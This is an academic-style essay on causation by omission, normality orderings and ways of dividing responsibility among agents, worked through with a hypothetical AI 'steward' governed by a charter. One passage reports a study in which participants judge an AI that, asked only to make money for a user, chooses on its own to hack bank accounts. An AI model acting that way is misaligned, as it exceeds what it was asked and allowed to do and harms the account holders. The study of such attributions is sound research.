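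In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) build norms of this kind into the Halpern–Pearl definition. They start from pairs of stories that have the same equations but that most people judge differently. In one story, a forest fire (FF) starts if lightning strikes (L) or an arsonist drops a match (M), so FF = max(L, M). Both happen, and it seems reasonable to call both causes. In the other, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man survives. With A for the poison, B for the antidote and VS for survival, VS = max(1 − A, B), which has the same form with "no poison" in place of lightning. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was nothing for it to neutralize. Any test that uses only the equations must treat the match and the antidote alike, just as it must treat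 the arsonist and the idle steward alike, so the definition needs further information.

### A ranking of possible situations

The extra information is a normality ordering. A world here is a list of values for all the variables that the model explains. The ordering ranks some pairs of worlds by how normal they are. In symbols, s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′, s ≻ s′ means that s is strictly more normal, and s ≡ s′ means that they are equally normal. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and the relation is transitive (if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″). Two worlds may also be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

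"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality or the law demands, what an institution's policy says, or how a heart or an engine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock let the user choose the meaning, but they offer a rough guide for comparing whole worlds by the values of their variables. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and no variable has a less typical one. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Variables typically follow their equations, so flowers that die in a drought when nobody waters them do not make a world less normal.

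The new clause goes into AC2(a), the part of the definition that looks for a witness world. That world must now satisfy

witness world ⪰ actual world.

A candidate is a cause only if we can undo the outcome without making the situation less normal. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional and leave the routine parts alone. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a man who always leaves work at 5.30 and gets home at 6. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6.10. We blame the traffic and not his leaving at 5.30, although he would have been home on time if he had left at 5.20.

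Halpern's version ranked all worlds on a single scale of normality. The later version has to allow incomparable worlds to handle the antidote case. The actual world has antidote and no poison, while the only witness world has poison and no antidote. If both substances are atypical things to put in coffee, each world is more normal than the other on one variable, so the two are incomparable. The witness world is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

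The normality ordering also grades the causes that pass. A cause's best witness is a witness world for which no other witness is more normal. The more normal the best witness is, the more readily we should call something a cause.

### The flowers under four views

Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D = 1 if the flowers die. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W),

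which is the warehouse equation with watering in place of the steward's intervention. Writing worlds in the order (H, W, D), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the weather is (0, 0, 0), in which it stays cool. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), in which the neighbour waters the flowers.

Halpern and Hitchcock list four positions that philosophers have taken on such cases. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions cause anything. Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept them as genuine causes. Sarah McGrath counts the neighbour's omission as a cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Nobody in the dispute doubts the equation, so Halpern and Hitchcock represent the positions as different rankings of the three worlds.

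| View | Ranking | Hot weather | Neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0,0,0) ≻ (1,0,1) ≻ (1,1,0) | cause | not a cause |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | (0,0,0) ≻ (1,1,0) ⪰ (1,0,1) | better cause | weaker cause |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0,0,0) ≡ (1,1,0) ⪰ (1,0,1), or nearly so | cause | about equally a cause |
| Depends on the norm (McGrath) | (1,1,0) ⪰ (1,0,1) only if the neighbour was supposed to water | cause | cause only if the norm exists |

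The first ranking treats any absence as more typical than an event. This requires a clear line between absences and events, and Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that there always is one. If the hero of a film survives poison gas by holding her breath, for example, that could be described as an act or as an absence of breathing. On the third ranking, every neighbour is a cause of the flowers' death, whether or not they were asked to water them, which is the same problem as in the steward's case.

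McGrath's view is the only one of the four that distinguishes one neighbour from another. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that the norm could apply to a neighbour who had promised to water the flowers or had a standing arrangement with the owner. It could also apply to one who saw the flowers wilting, knew how much the owner loved them, and could have watered them with very little trouble. A steward with cameras and spare crews would be in this last position almost all the time, so a norm that broad would make most of its omissions count as causes again. McGrath's view can help only if somebody gives the steward narrower norms.

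### How people judge

The best-known experiment on norms and causes is by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, and is described by Halpern and Hitchcock. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but in practice both do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to +3, with either the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem or the statement that the assistant did. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

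Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and got 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. Subtracting 4 converts these to 0.05 and −1.49 on the original scale. The gap is statistically significant but less than half the original size, and the professor's rating is almost exactly neutral. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant's conduct was the same in both stories, so people seem to be comparing the candidate causes with each other, as a graded definition would predict.

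Both of these people acted, but the steward's problem is what it fails to do. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) reports six experiments, most of them on omissions. In the first, Zach, a player of an invented sport called Bash Ball, does not warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. For half of the 58 participants the rules let Zach speak to Harmon, and for the other half they did not. In the first group, 72% agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out, compared with 24% in the second.

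Their second experiment is closer to a steward's job. A machine breaks down because nobody has oiled it. Oiling it was Janet's job, and in one version of the story Kate was her backup. Of the 37 people who read that version, 92% said that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown. Of the 28 who read a version in which nobody expected Kate to do it, 21% said so. About 95% blamed Janet's omission in both versions, so making Kate responsible too did not reduce the blame on Janet. This is slightly at odds with the pen case, where the assistant's score changed with the professor's.

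Survey answers can reflect what people think the experimenter wants, so Henne and colleagues also tried a memory task. Participants read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down and later had to fill in the verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered it as "caused", compared with 48% when she was not. The norm still had an effect, though nearly half misremembered the verb even when there was no norm.

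Henne reconsiders this explanation in *Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (2019). He suggests that norms affect these judgments indirectly, by making certain alternatives seem relevant, and that a norm may have less effect if people are led to consider those alternatives in some other way. If that is right, members of an inquiry who spent a week going through everything the steward could have done might come to see the steward's omissions as causes even where it had no duty to act.

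People might also judge an AI system differently from Kate or Zach. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 80 and the user 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In a further study that reversed the roles, a human who decided to hack after an AI had told them only to make money scored above 90.

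These results suggest that people would not excuse an autonomous steward as a mere tool. They are less informative about omissions, because in all five studies the damage comes from an act, the hacking of the accounts. The only relevant omission is the developer's failure to run its safety tests. Participants rated a developer that skipped them about as causal as one that ran them, learned of the danger and released the system anyway. Carro and Lagnado also found that when they described the AI that chose to hack as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's score fell from 51 to 25. A steward's regulator should therefore not expect public opinion to meet the requirement that a verdict stay the same when someone describes the facts with more variables.

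### A steward with a charter

Suppose a charter has two articles: the steward must not interfere in private choices, and it must stop attacks that would kill large numbers of people. We use the charter to determine which of the steward's actions are typical. The cases below differ only in the ranking. In each, the equation is D = H × (1 − V), the actual world is (H, V, D) = (1, 0, 1), and the witness for the steward's omission is (1, 1, 0).

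The first example is a bad marriage. H = 1 if two people decide to marry, V = 1 if the steward keeps them apart, and D = 1 if they end up miserable together. The charter forbids V = 1, so V = 0 is the typical value. The witness for the steward's inaction replaces a permitted act with a forbidden one, so it is less normal than the actual world. The inaction therefore fails the new clause and is not a cause, and its degree of responsibility drops from 1 to 0. Marrying and not marrying are both ordinary, so the witness for the couple's decision, (0, 0, 0), is as normal as what happened, and their decision remains a cause.

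Now suppose that someone releases an engineered virus, the steward could have stopped it and did not, and two million people die. The typical value of V depends on H this time, since the charter calls for action only if there is an attack. Halpern and Hitchcock allow for this. They suggest, for example, that a dam may typically hold in ordinary weather and typically break in abnormally heavy rain. The ranking is then

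(0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1).

A world without an attack is the most normal, followed by one in which the steward stops an attack, and then the actual world. The steward's omission and the attacker's action are both causes, and the 1/(k + 1) rule gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. Under the normality ordering, the attacker counts as more of a cause because the attacker has the more normal witness.

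The charter does not cover the warehouse fire. If we take this to mean that acting and not acting are equally proper, then (1, 1, 0) ≡ (1, 0, 1). The new clause requires only that the witness be *at least* as normal, so the steward's inaction again counts as a cause, with degree of responsibility 1. The same would hold for almost everything else the charter leaves out, and no charter could cover more than a tiny part of what a ubiquitous agent can affect. The charter therefore needs a third article stating that the steward is not expected to act in the remaining cases. With that article, V = 0 is typical, the witness is less normal, and the steward's degree of responsibility for the warehouse fire is 0.

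This residual article decides nearly every case, and it can give ugly results. If the steward watches through a building's cameras as a family of five burns to death, its degree is 0 unless five deaths count as a large number. A charter could also only limit the steward's own acts, for example by banning it from helping anybody make a virus, and never make prevention a goal. Holding back would then be typical even during a pandemic, and the steward would have degree 0 for two million deaths that it could have prevented. If that verdict seems wrong, the fault lies with the charter, and the definition has no way to correct it.

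A well-drafted charter would do much better in the case of a thousand fires and a single crew, where the steward sent its crew to the family at number 417 and still counted as a cause of the other 999 losses. Suppose the charter says to send the crew where most lives are at stake. Then C = 417 is the typical choice. In every witness world the crew goes somewhere with fewer lives at stake, which is less normal than what happened, so the steward is a cause of none of the 999 losses. If the steward sends the crew to the garden shed instead, the world in which the crew goes to the family is more normal than what happened, and the steward is a cause of the family's deaths. The steward could work all this out before sending anyone, so this case meets the requirement that it can use the verdict in advance.

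The other 998 fires complicate this account. If every destination except 417 breaks the charter equally, a world in which the crew goes to another building is as normal as the one in which it goes to the shed. So by breaking the rule once, the steward becomes a cause of all 998 other losses. Grading reduces the problem, because the family's deaths have a more normal witness than those losses do. We could also call all the wrong destinations incomparable, which would remove the 998 altogether, but the charter gives no reason to prefer that.

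In the pandemic, the hazard-maker was a greater cause than the steward because the steward's duty arose only once there was an attack. The order can change if the steward was already in breach. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a legal case in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. They rank Anne's negligence as less typical than carelessness by Bob, but more typical than malice. If Bob was careless, Anne is the greater cause of the fire, because undoing her negligence removes the less typical fault; if he was malicious, Bob is the greater cause. Similarly, a steward that negligently left the warehouse sprinklers off when its charter required it to keep them on would be a greater cause of the damage than a caretaker who carelessly dropped a cigarette, but a lesser cause than an arsonist.

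These verdicts can change when the same events are described with different variables, depending on how the charter's categories match those variables. Suppose the thousand arsonists belong to one conspiracy and each of their fires kills one person. If a single variable represents the whole plot, it is an attack that kills a thousand people, and the steward is a cause of the deaths with degree 1. If each fire has its own variable, there are a thousand crimes with one victim each. None of them is large enough for the second article to apply, so the steward's degree is 0 for each. An article that told the steward to add up the victims of connected crimes would handle this example, but somebody would have to decide which crimes are connected.

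### Norms that need a causal verdict first

The pen experiment works because the department has a policy, and we can see that Professor Smith broke it without knowing whether taking the pen caused anything. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that this would not be true if the norm were "don't cause problems", because we would have to judge what caused the problem before we could tell whether anyone had broken the norm.

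This is awkward for a steward because many people would want its charter to include the rule "do not cause harm". Suppose that this is the only rule, that it covers omissions, and that holding back is typical unless it breaks the rule. The warehouse burns. If we assume that the steward's inaction caused the damage, it broke the rule, so V = 0 is atypical. The witness is then more normal than the actual world, and the inaction counts as a cause under the definition, as assumed. If we assume instead that the inaction did not cause the damage, it broke no rule, so V = 0 is typical. The witness is then less normal than the actual world, and the inaction does not count as a cause, again as assumed. Both answers are consistent, and nothing in the charter favours either one.

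Careful wording can keep the article about attacks from being circular. "If an attack would kill more than a hundred people unless you act, then act" refers only to what would happen with and without the steward's action. The model's equations supply that information before any judgment of actual causation.

The article about private choices is harder to write. A steward that changes the timing of a traffic light changes who meets whom, and eventually who marries whom. If "interfering" means causing people to choose differently, the definition is circular again, because the article relies on the causal judgments it was meant to settle. The charter would do better to name kinds of act, such as lying to people, blocking their messages or stopping them from travelling, because anyone can recognize those without tracing their effects.

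### The steward that helps too often

Norms can come from habit as well as from a charter. Flora's failure to water her neighbour's orchids counts as a cause because she usually waters them, so if habit sets the defaults, her kindness makes her responsible.

Suppose that for ten years the steward puts out every warehouse fire in one city and none in another, although its charter doesn't require it to do so in either. Then it lets one warehouse burn in each. If frequency decides what is typical, V = 1 is typical in the first city and V = 0 in the second, so the steward's degree of responsibility is 1 for the fire in the first city and 0 for the fire in the second. Under this rule, the best way for a steward to keep its responsibility low would be never to help anyone.

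Frequency can also fail to settle whether an omission is normal. Beebee imagines that Flora likes doing regular favours for her neighbours but always stops after a month or so. If she stops watering the orchids after thirty days, that is abnormal compared with the past month but normal compared with her other favours, and Beebee sees no principled way to choose between the two comparisons. If a steward ran its services as six-month trials, the same question would arise each time one ended.

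The obvious remedy is to let the charter take priority over habit, and the pen experiment gives this some support. The professors take pens as routinely as the assistants do, so only the rule separates them, and people's answers followed the rule. Beebee supports the same conclusion with an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which a park ranger fails to inspect a rotten tree and it falls on some rare flowers. We count the ranger's failure as a cause even if it is her first day and she has no habits to depart from. But Halpern and Hitchcock note that psychologists and philosophers still argue about how much weight people give to rules and how much to frequency when the two conflict.

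Ignoring habit completely would also be a mistake. If the first city closed its fire stations in the fifth year because the steward was putting out every fire, then stopping without warning seems to make the steward responsible for what burns. The charter could cover this with an article against withdrawing a service without notice when people depend on it. The steward would then be responsible for failing to give notice, and its generosity would create no duty beyond warning people before it stops.

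The opposite case is a steward with a reputation for neglect. Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether people could escape responsibility by becoming known for not doing things, like a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but whom everyone knows to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour is still just as much to blame, but that people would call the neighbour less of a cause and put some of the responsibility on the owner for choosing such a person. If a civilization gave its fire service to a steward with a poor record, people might likewise hold the civilization partly responsible for the steward's omissions.

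### Should causes depend on norms at all?

Beebee rejects the everyday definition mainly because she thinks that what caused what should not depend on human rules. If it did, it would vary from one person to another. Suppose you think a drug company should have foreseen a side effect and I don't. Then the company's failure to warn patients caused their illness by your standards but not by mine. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, raises similar worries. There are many kinds of norm, and a complete theory would have to specify which ones count and how to weigh them when they conflict. And if the rule about who may borrow pens from the department office helps determine what caused the receptionist's problem, then causation does not exist independently of our minds and language.

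Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their notion of actual causation is partly subjective, somewhat vague, and dependent on values and context, but they reply that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". Once we have chosen suitable variables, the equations are objective, and the ordering never changes what would have happened according to them. Hitchcock and Knobe think the practical purpose of judging actual causation is to find a good place to intervene. If the department wants to have pens next week, it makes more sense to speak to the professors than to the assistants.

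I find this reply fairly convincing where a steward is concerned.

Two regulators who disagree about the warehouse can still agree that D = H × (1 − V) and that the steward could have saved the building. They disagree about whether the steward was supposed to act, and they can settle that by reading the charter. Beebee would draw nearly the same distinctions, but as differences between adequate and inadequate explanations. Halpern and Hitchcock describe their disagreement with the traditional view in much the same way. Both sides accept an objective structure and a practical selection from it, but they disagree about which of the two the word "cause" refers to.

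Henne and colleagues tried to test Beebee's claim that people who call omissions causes are confusing causing with explaining. They asked some students whether Kate's omission caused a machine to break down, and others whether it broke down because she did not oil it. The average answers were almost identical, at 10.73 and 10.63 on a 14-point scale. Students who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less willing to call the omission a cause, though one might expect them to be less willing if doing so were a confusion. Henne and colleagues admit that this is an inference from a negative result. People who do confuse the two ideas would also be expected to give matching answers, so the experiment is weak evidence against Beebee's claim.

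McDonald hopes to do without norms by being stricter about which models we may use. This can work for the antidote example. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves point out that if we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralized any poison, the original definition gives the right answer without norms, because that variable was 0. But this kind of remedy can't help with the steward. Unlike the antidote, which was never a but-for cause of the man's survival, the steward's inaction is a but-for cause of the fire in every accurate model.

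Norms are the remaining option, but relying on them lets mistakes in the charter pass into the causal finding. For an omission on which the harm straightforwardly depended, the verdict under the extended definition depends on whether acting would have prevented the harm and whether acting was at least as normal as holding back. The charter determines what counts as normal. If the charter overlooks famine, its residual article would keep the steward from ever counting as a cause of one. A regulator could guard against this by recording the plain but-for finding next to the filtered one, so that a famine the steward could have prevented would at least show up as a reason to amend the charter.

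## Eleven voters and a steward with a veto: dividing responsibility among agents

A charter can settle whether the steward's inaction counts as a cause, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility among many agents who produced an outcome together. Suppose eleven citizens vote unanimously for a chemical plant that will poison the river of a town downstream. The steward has a veto over such decisions and does not use it, so the plant goes up. Let Xᵢ = 1 if citizen i approves the plant, V = 1 if the steward vetoes it, and P = 1 if it goes up. With M = 1 when at least six citizens approve, the equation is

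P = M × (1 − V).

Each citizen has degree of responsibility 1/6, as in the plain 11–0 election. Setting the veto V to 1 doesn't raise this degree, because the plant then fails however the citizen votes. The steward has degree 1 despite only standing by, because setting V to 1 stops the plant without any other change. A larger unanimous vote would lower each citizen's degree but not the steward's.

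The twelve degrees add up to 11/6 + 1 = 17/6, or nearly 3, so a court could not use them directly to split the bill for cleaning the river. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight. The degree becomes wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)), where wt(W) is the total weight of the other variables that have to change. Nothing else has to change for the steward, so its degree is 1 whatever its weight. Their own example has the same problem. Two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, and the weights are supposed to make the first person more responsible. The porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both people have degree 1, with or without weights.

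### Shares that add up to one

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, measure the blameworthiness of groups before that of individuals. They imagine a hundred fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects ten others to overfish, so he does too. No fisherman could have made much difference alone, so each gets almost no blame when assessed individually, even though the group killed the fish.

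A group's rating depends on the best thing its members could have organized. If that would have lowered the probability of the harm by δ, the rating is

δ × (N − extra cost)/N,

where N is a constant that controls how heavily cost counts. It does not matter whether the members would have wanted to organize, only whether they could have and at what price.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the rating of the whole group among its members, and propose three axioms for doing so:

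- Efficiency: the individual ratings add up to the rating of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents makes no difference.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group's rating in one scenario as in another, it gets at least as much blame in the first.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies all three. It is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time, in random order. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the group's rating when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With n agents and v(S) for the rating of group S, agent i's share is

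Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every group S that does not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i.

Assume for now that organizing costs nothing and always works. A group could then have stopped the plant if it contains the steward or at least six citizens. Such a group has rating 1, and any other has rating 0. In a random ordering of the twelve agents, the steward adds 1 if at most five citizens come before it and 0 otherwise. For each number s of citizens, there are C(11, s) possible groups, each with probability s!(11 − s)!/12!, so the probability that exactly s citizens come before the steward is 1/12. The steward adds 1 for the six values of s from 0 to 5, so its share is 6/12 = 1/2.

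A citizen is decisive only if she is sixth in line and the steward is still to come. She is sixth with probability 1/12, and the steward then has one of the six later places, out of the eleven left, with probability 6/11. Her share is therefore 1/12 × 6/11 = 1/22, and the eleven citizens together get the other half.

The steward's share is 1/2 whenever an odd number of citizens vote unanimously for the plant. A closer vote reduces it. If the plant wins 6–5, the steward or any one of its six supporters could have stopped it alone, so these seven agents get 1/7 each and the five opponents get nothing. The Shapley value also gives 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election but 1/100 to each winning voter in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern had wanted a definition that distinguished these two cases, and reported that Halpern was working on one with the economist Itzhak Gilboa.

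Organizing usually takes effort, though. Suppose that any group with the steward in it still has rating 1, but a group of six or more citizens without the steward has only rating r, because they would have to find one another and agree. The steward's share of responsibility becomes 1 − r/2 and each citizen's becomes r/22. If the citizens could not have organized at all, r is 0 and the steward bears all the responsibility. The steward could therefore cut its share from 1 to 1/2 by building a forum where opponents of a project can easily meet, even if nobody uses it.

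Friedenberg and Halpern find a related effect in a committee of seven, where five members vote no and a useful bill fails. One of the five believes that n members applying pressure could have raised everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Given her beliefs, the whole committee's rating is about 0.390 and her own share is 0.073. If she believes the increase would have been only 3n points, the committee's rating falls to 0.317, but her share rises to 0.079 because more depends on her own vote when persuasion is weak.

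An agent's share also depends on its abilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines the Shapley value with the NESS test and applies it to two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, one car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the other 40%. The better car gets a share of 0.64 and the worse one 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked, and nobody is responsible for that part. If the better car could have stopped with certainty, the same method would give 0.8 and 0.2. On this measure, the most capable agent tends to get the largest share, and a steward would usually be that agent.

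### Objections to the division

The Shapley value helps little with the thousand fires. Each fire has an arsonist and a steward, either of whom could have prevented it alone, so each gets 1/2. The steward therefore has the same share in the burned shed, the family's deaths and Maite's coffee. Adding agents makes the problem worse. If 98 neighbours could each have saved the warehouse with a phone call, all hundred agents get equal shares, and the arsonist's share falls from 1/2 to 1/100 because other people did nothing.

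*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that the Shapley value can also assign an agent more blame for doing better. Suppose a storm threatens a hundred homes. The steward can leave the floodgates to the town council, or save ten homes by piling sandbags on the only road to the gates. The council could save all hundred by opening the gates, but it sleeps through the storm.

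If the steward leaves the gates to the council, all hundred homes flood. The steward alone could have saved ten, and the council alone could have saved them all. The steward's share of the loss is ½ × 10 + ½ × (100 − 100) = 5 homes, and the council's is 95. If the steward uses the sandbags, ninety homes flood. Neither could have saved more homes alone, since the council could not have reached the gates, but together they could have saved all ninety. Each one's share is therefore 45 homes, so the steward's share is 40 homes larger than if it had left the gates to the council, even though it saved ten homes.

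Triantafyllou and colleagues count this as a defect because it discourages agents from improving. It is less clearly a defect when the agent is a steward, because the sandbags also made the council powerless, and people might well want to hold a steward responsible for that. But the steward would be held just as responsible if the steward had known for certain that the council would sleep.

Other rules give other answers for the plant. The Banzhaf index gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, instead of averaging over orders, as the Shapley value does. The steward again gets 1/2, but each citizen gets 252/2048, or about 0.12, so the total is about 1.85 for a single plant. Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider a condition they call rationality, under which no group gets more blame than the loss it could have avoided. A single citizen could not have avoided any of the loss, so each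 citizen gets 0 and the steward can get the full 1. The figure of 1/2 therefore depends on accepting Friedenberg and Halpern's axioms, which not everybody does. The philosopher D. E. Cooper, whom they mention, would presumably reject Efficiency, because he compared some collective wrongs to a good stew, whose flavour nobody can divide among the ingredients.

Courts do not always divide damages among the responsible parties. Suppose the polluted river costs the town downstream $22 million. The steward's Shapley share is $11 million and each citizen's is $1 million. Under joint and several liability, a common rule in American law, the town could collect all $22 million from the steward, leaving the steward to recover what it could from the citizens. Friedenberg and Halpern take this to show that the law has other aims when it sets penalties, and they expect shares to matter again when the party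 that paid seeks recovery from the others.

### Who could have guaranteed a different outcome

Another approach looks for agents who could certainly have prevented the outcome, rather than assigning each agent a share of responsibility. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) start from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act "only if he could have done otherwise", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt put it in a 1969 paper attacking the principle. Naumov and Tao take "could have done otherwise" to mean that, at some point in the process, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the other agents did. Such an agent is counterfactually responsible for the outcome.

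The steward had such a strategy because it could veto the plant. No citizen did, because the other ten could approve the plant without her. If the plant had won 6–5 in a secret ballot, each of its six supporters would be a but-for cause with degree 1, but none would be counterfactually responsible, since none could have guaranteed that five others would vote no. If the citizens voted aloud and in turn, a citizen who said yes after five others had said no would be responsible, because a no from her would have been the sixth.

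Counterfactual responsibility requires more than ubiquity does, because the agent's strategy has to work whatever everybody else does. Holding a traffic light on red might have kept two strangers from meeting, but it would not have guaranteed that they never met. Many of the steward's small omissions therefore don't make it responsible. But the steward often has some drastic action that would guarantee the result, such as locking one of the strangers up, so this requirement narrows its responsibility only somewhat.

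In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe two ways this approach can go wrong. There is a responsibility gap if a bad outcome occurs and no single agent is responsible for it, and diffusion of responsibility if several agents are. Jiang and Naumov point out that diffusion encourages each party to blame the others or to wait for somebody else to act.

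Suppose we treat the eleven citizens as one assembly that decides first, after which the steward may veto. Three of the American colonies had this arrangement with the English king. If a bad bill becomes law, both the assembly and the steward could have prevented it, so responsibility is diffused between them. Yet when we modelled the citizens as eleven people with secret ballots, only the steward was responsible. The verdict therefore depends on whether we describe the same citizens as one agent or eleven, which a regulator would want to avoid.

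Naumov and Tao prove that two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, meaning that from the start it can force any possible outcome whatever the other does. Their theorem covers procedures in which agents act in turn and know what has already happened. When the only outcomes are yes and no, it has a short proof, based on the fact that in a finite procedure of this kind, either one agent can guarantee an outcome or the other can prevent it.

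- Suppose neither agent is a dictator. Then there is an outcome that agent A cannot guarantee. Call it yes.
- Agent B can therefore guarantee no.
- Since B is not a dictator, B cannot also guarantee yes, so A can guarantee no.
- Both can guarantee no, so whenever the outcome is yes, both could have prevented it.

The plant can go ahead only if the assembly approves it and the steward doesn't veto it. To remove the resulting diffusion of responsibility, the civilization would have to abolish the veto or let the steward build plants against the assembly's wishes, and most people would probably prefer the diffusion to either change.

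With three or more agents, another option is what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship. Whatever course the process takes, it reaches a point where one agent can settle the matter either way, but which agent that is can vary. They prove that every procedure of this kind without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. However, an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. The United States Congress is a dictator in their sense because it can always kill a bill or pass it by overriding the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then lets it die, both are responsible for its failure.

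In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao show that a procedure for a yes-or-no decision has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship, provided that agents know what happened at earlier steps. The result also covers simultaneous votes. The procedure for the plant leaves no gap when the citizens approve a project, because the steward then has the final word and is responsible for what follows. But if the citizens unanimously reject a flood barrier in a secret ballot and the town later floods, nobody is responsible, because no citizen could have guaranteed the barrier's approval and the steward cannot approve a project they rejected. Letting the steward overrule rejections would close this gap but would also make the steward a dictator over every project.

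A steward could not escape responsibility by delegating. Naumov and Tao describe a university dean who can decide a question personally or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee an outcome, so the dean is the only person responsible, even for what the committee decides. By the same reasoning, a steward that could have made the decision about the plant, but gave it to the citizens and kept no veto, would still be responsible for the plant.

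Because strategies exist before anyone acts, a steward could use this notion in advance, at least in small cases. Large cases may require too much computation. Jiang and Naumov show that even when each agent acts only once and in a fixed order, checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion is generally believed to be harder than any NP-complete problem.

### A veto that needs three consents

Now suppose that the steward's veto works only if each of three panel members consents, and none of them has. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be 1 for consent and 0 otherwise. The equation is

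P = M × (1 − V × C₁ × C₂ × C₃).

The steward can no longer stop the plant by vetoing alone. All three panel members have to change before the outcome depends on the steward, so k = 3 and the steward's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/4. Each panel member also has degree 1/4, since the steward and the other two members would have to change first. Each citizen's degree stays at 1/6. If the steward had attempted a veto and the panel had refused it, the steward's degree would be 0 and each panel member's would be 1/3.

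The Shapley value changes much more. There are now fifteen agents, and a group can stop the plant if it contains six citizens, or the steward and the whole panel. In a random order, the steward and the three panel members all come before the sixth citizen exactly when they are among the first nine agents. That happens in C(9, 4) = 126 of the C(15, 4) = 1,365 ways to place them, or 6/65. Each of the four gets a quarter of this, which is 3/130, or about 2.3%. Each citizen gets 59/715, or about 8.3%.

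| Measure | Steward, free veto | Citizen, free veto | Steward, with panel | Panel member | Citizen, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/22 | 3/130 | 3/130 | 59/715 |
| Counterfactual responsibility | yes | no | no | no | no |

The two numerical measures now give opposite rankings of the steward and a citizen. The 1/(k + 1) rule assigns more responsibility to the steward, because its action becomes decisive after three changes and a citizen's only after five. The Shapley value assigns more to the citizen, because any six of the eleven citizens would be enough to change the outcome, while the veto requires four particular agents.

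Counterfactual responsibility leaves a gap here, because neither the steward nor any panel member or citizen could have guaranteed that the plant would fail. Jiang and Naumov discuss a real procedure with the same structure. In many American states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone, so nobody is responsible for the execution under this definition. The gap remains even if the order in which they decide is changed.

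*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) tries to close such gaps by finding someone responsible for the gap itself. A conference reviewer who fails to review a paper is responsible for that failure, but if nobody assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call the chair's responsibility second-order. They prove that when n agents act once each in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order up to the n-th.

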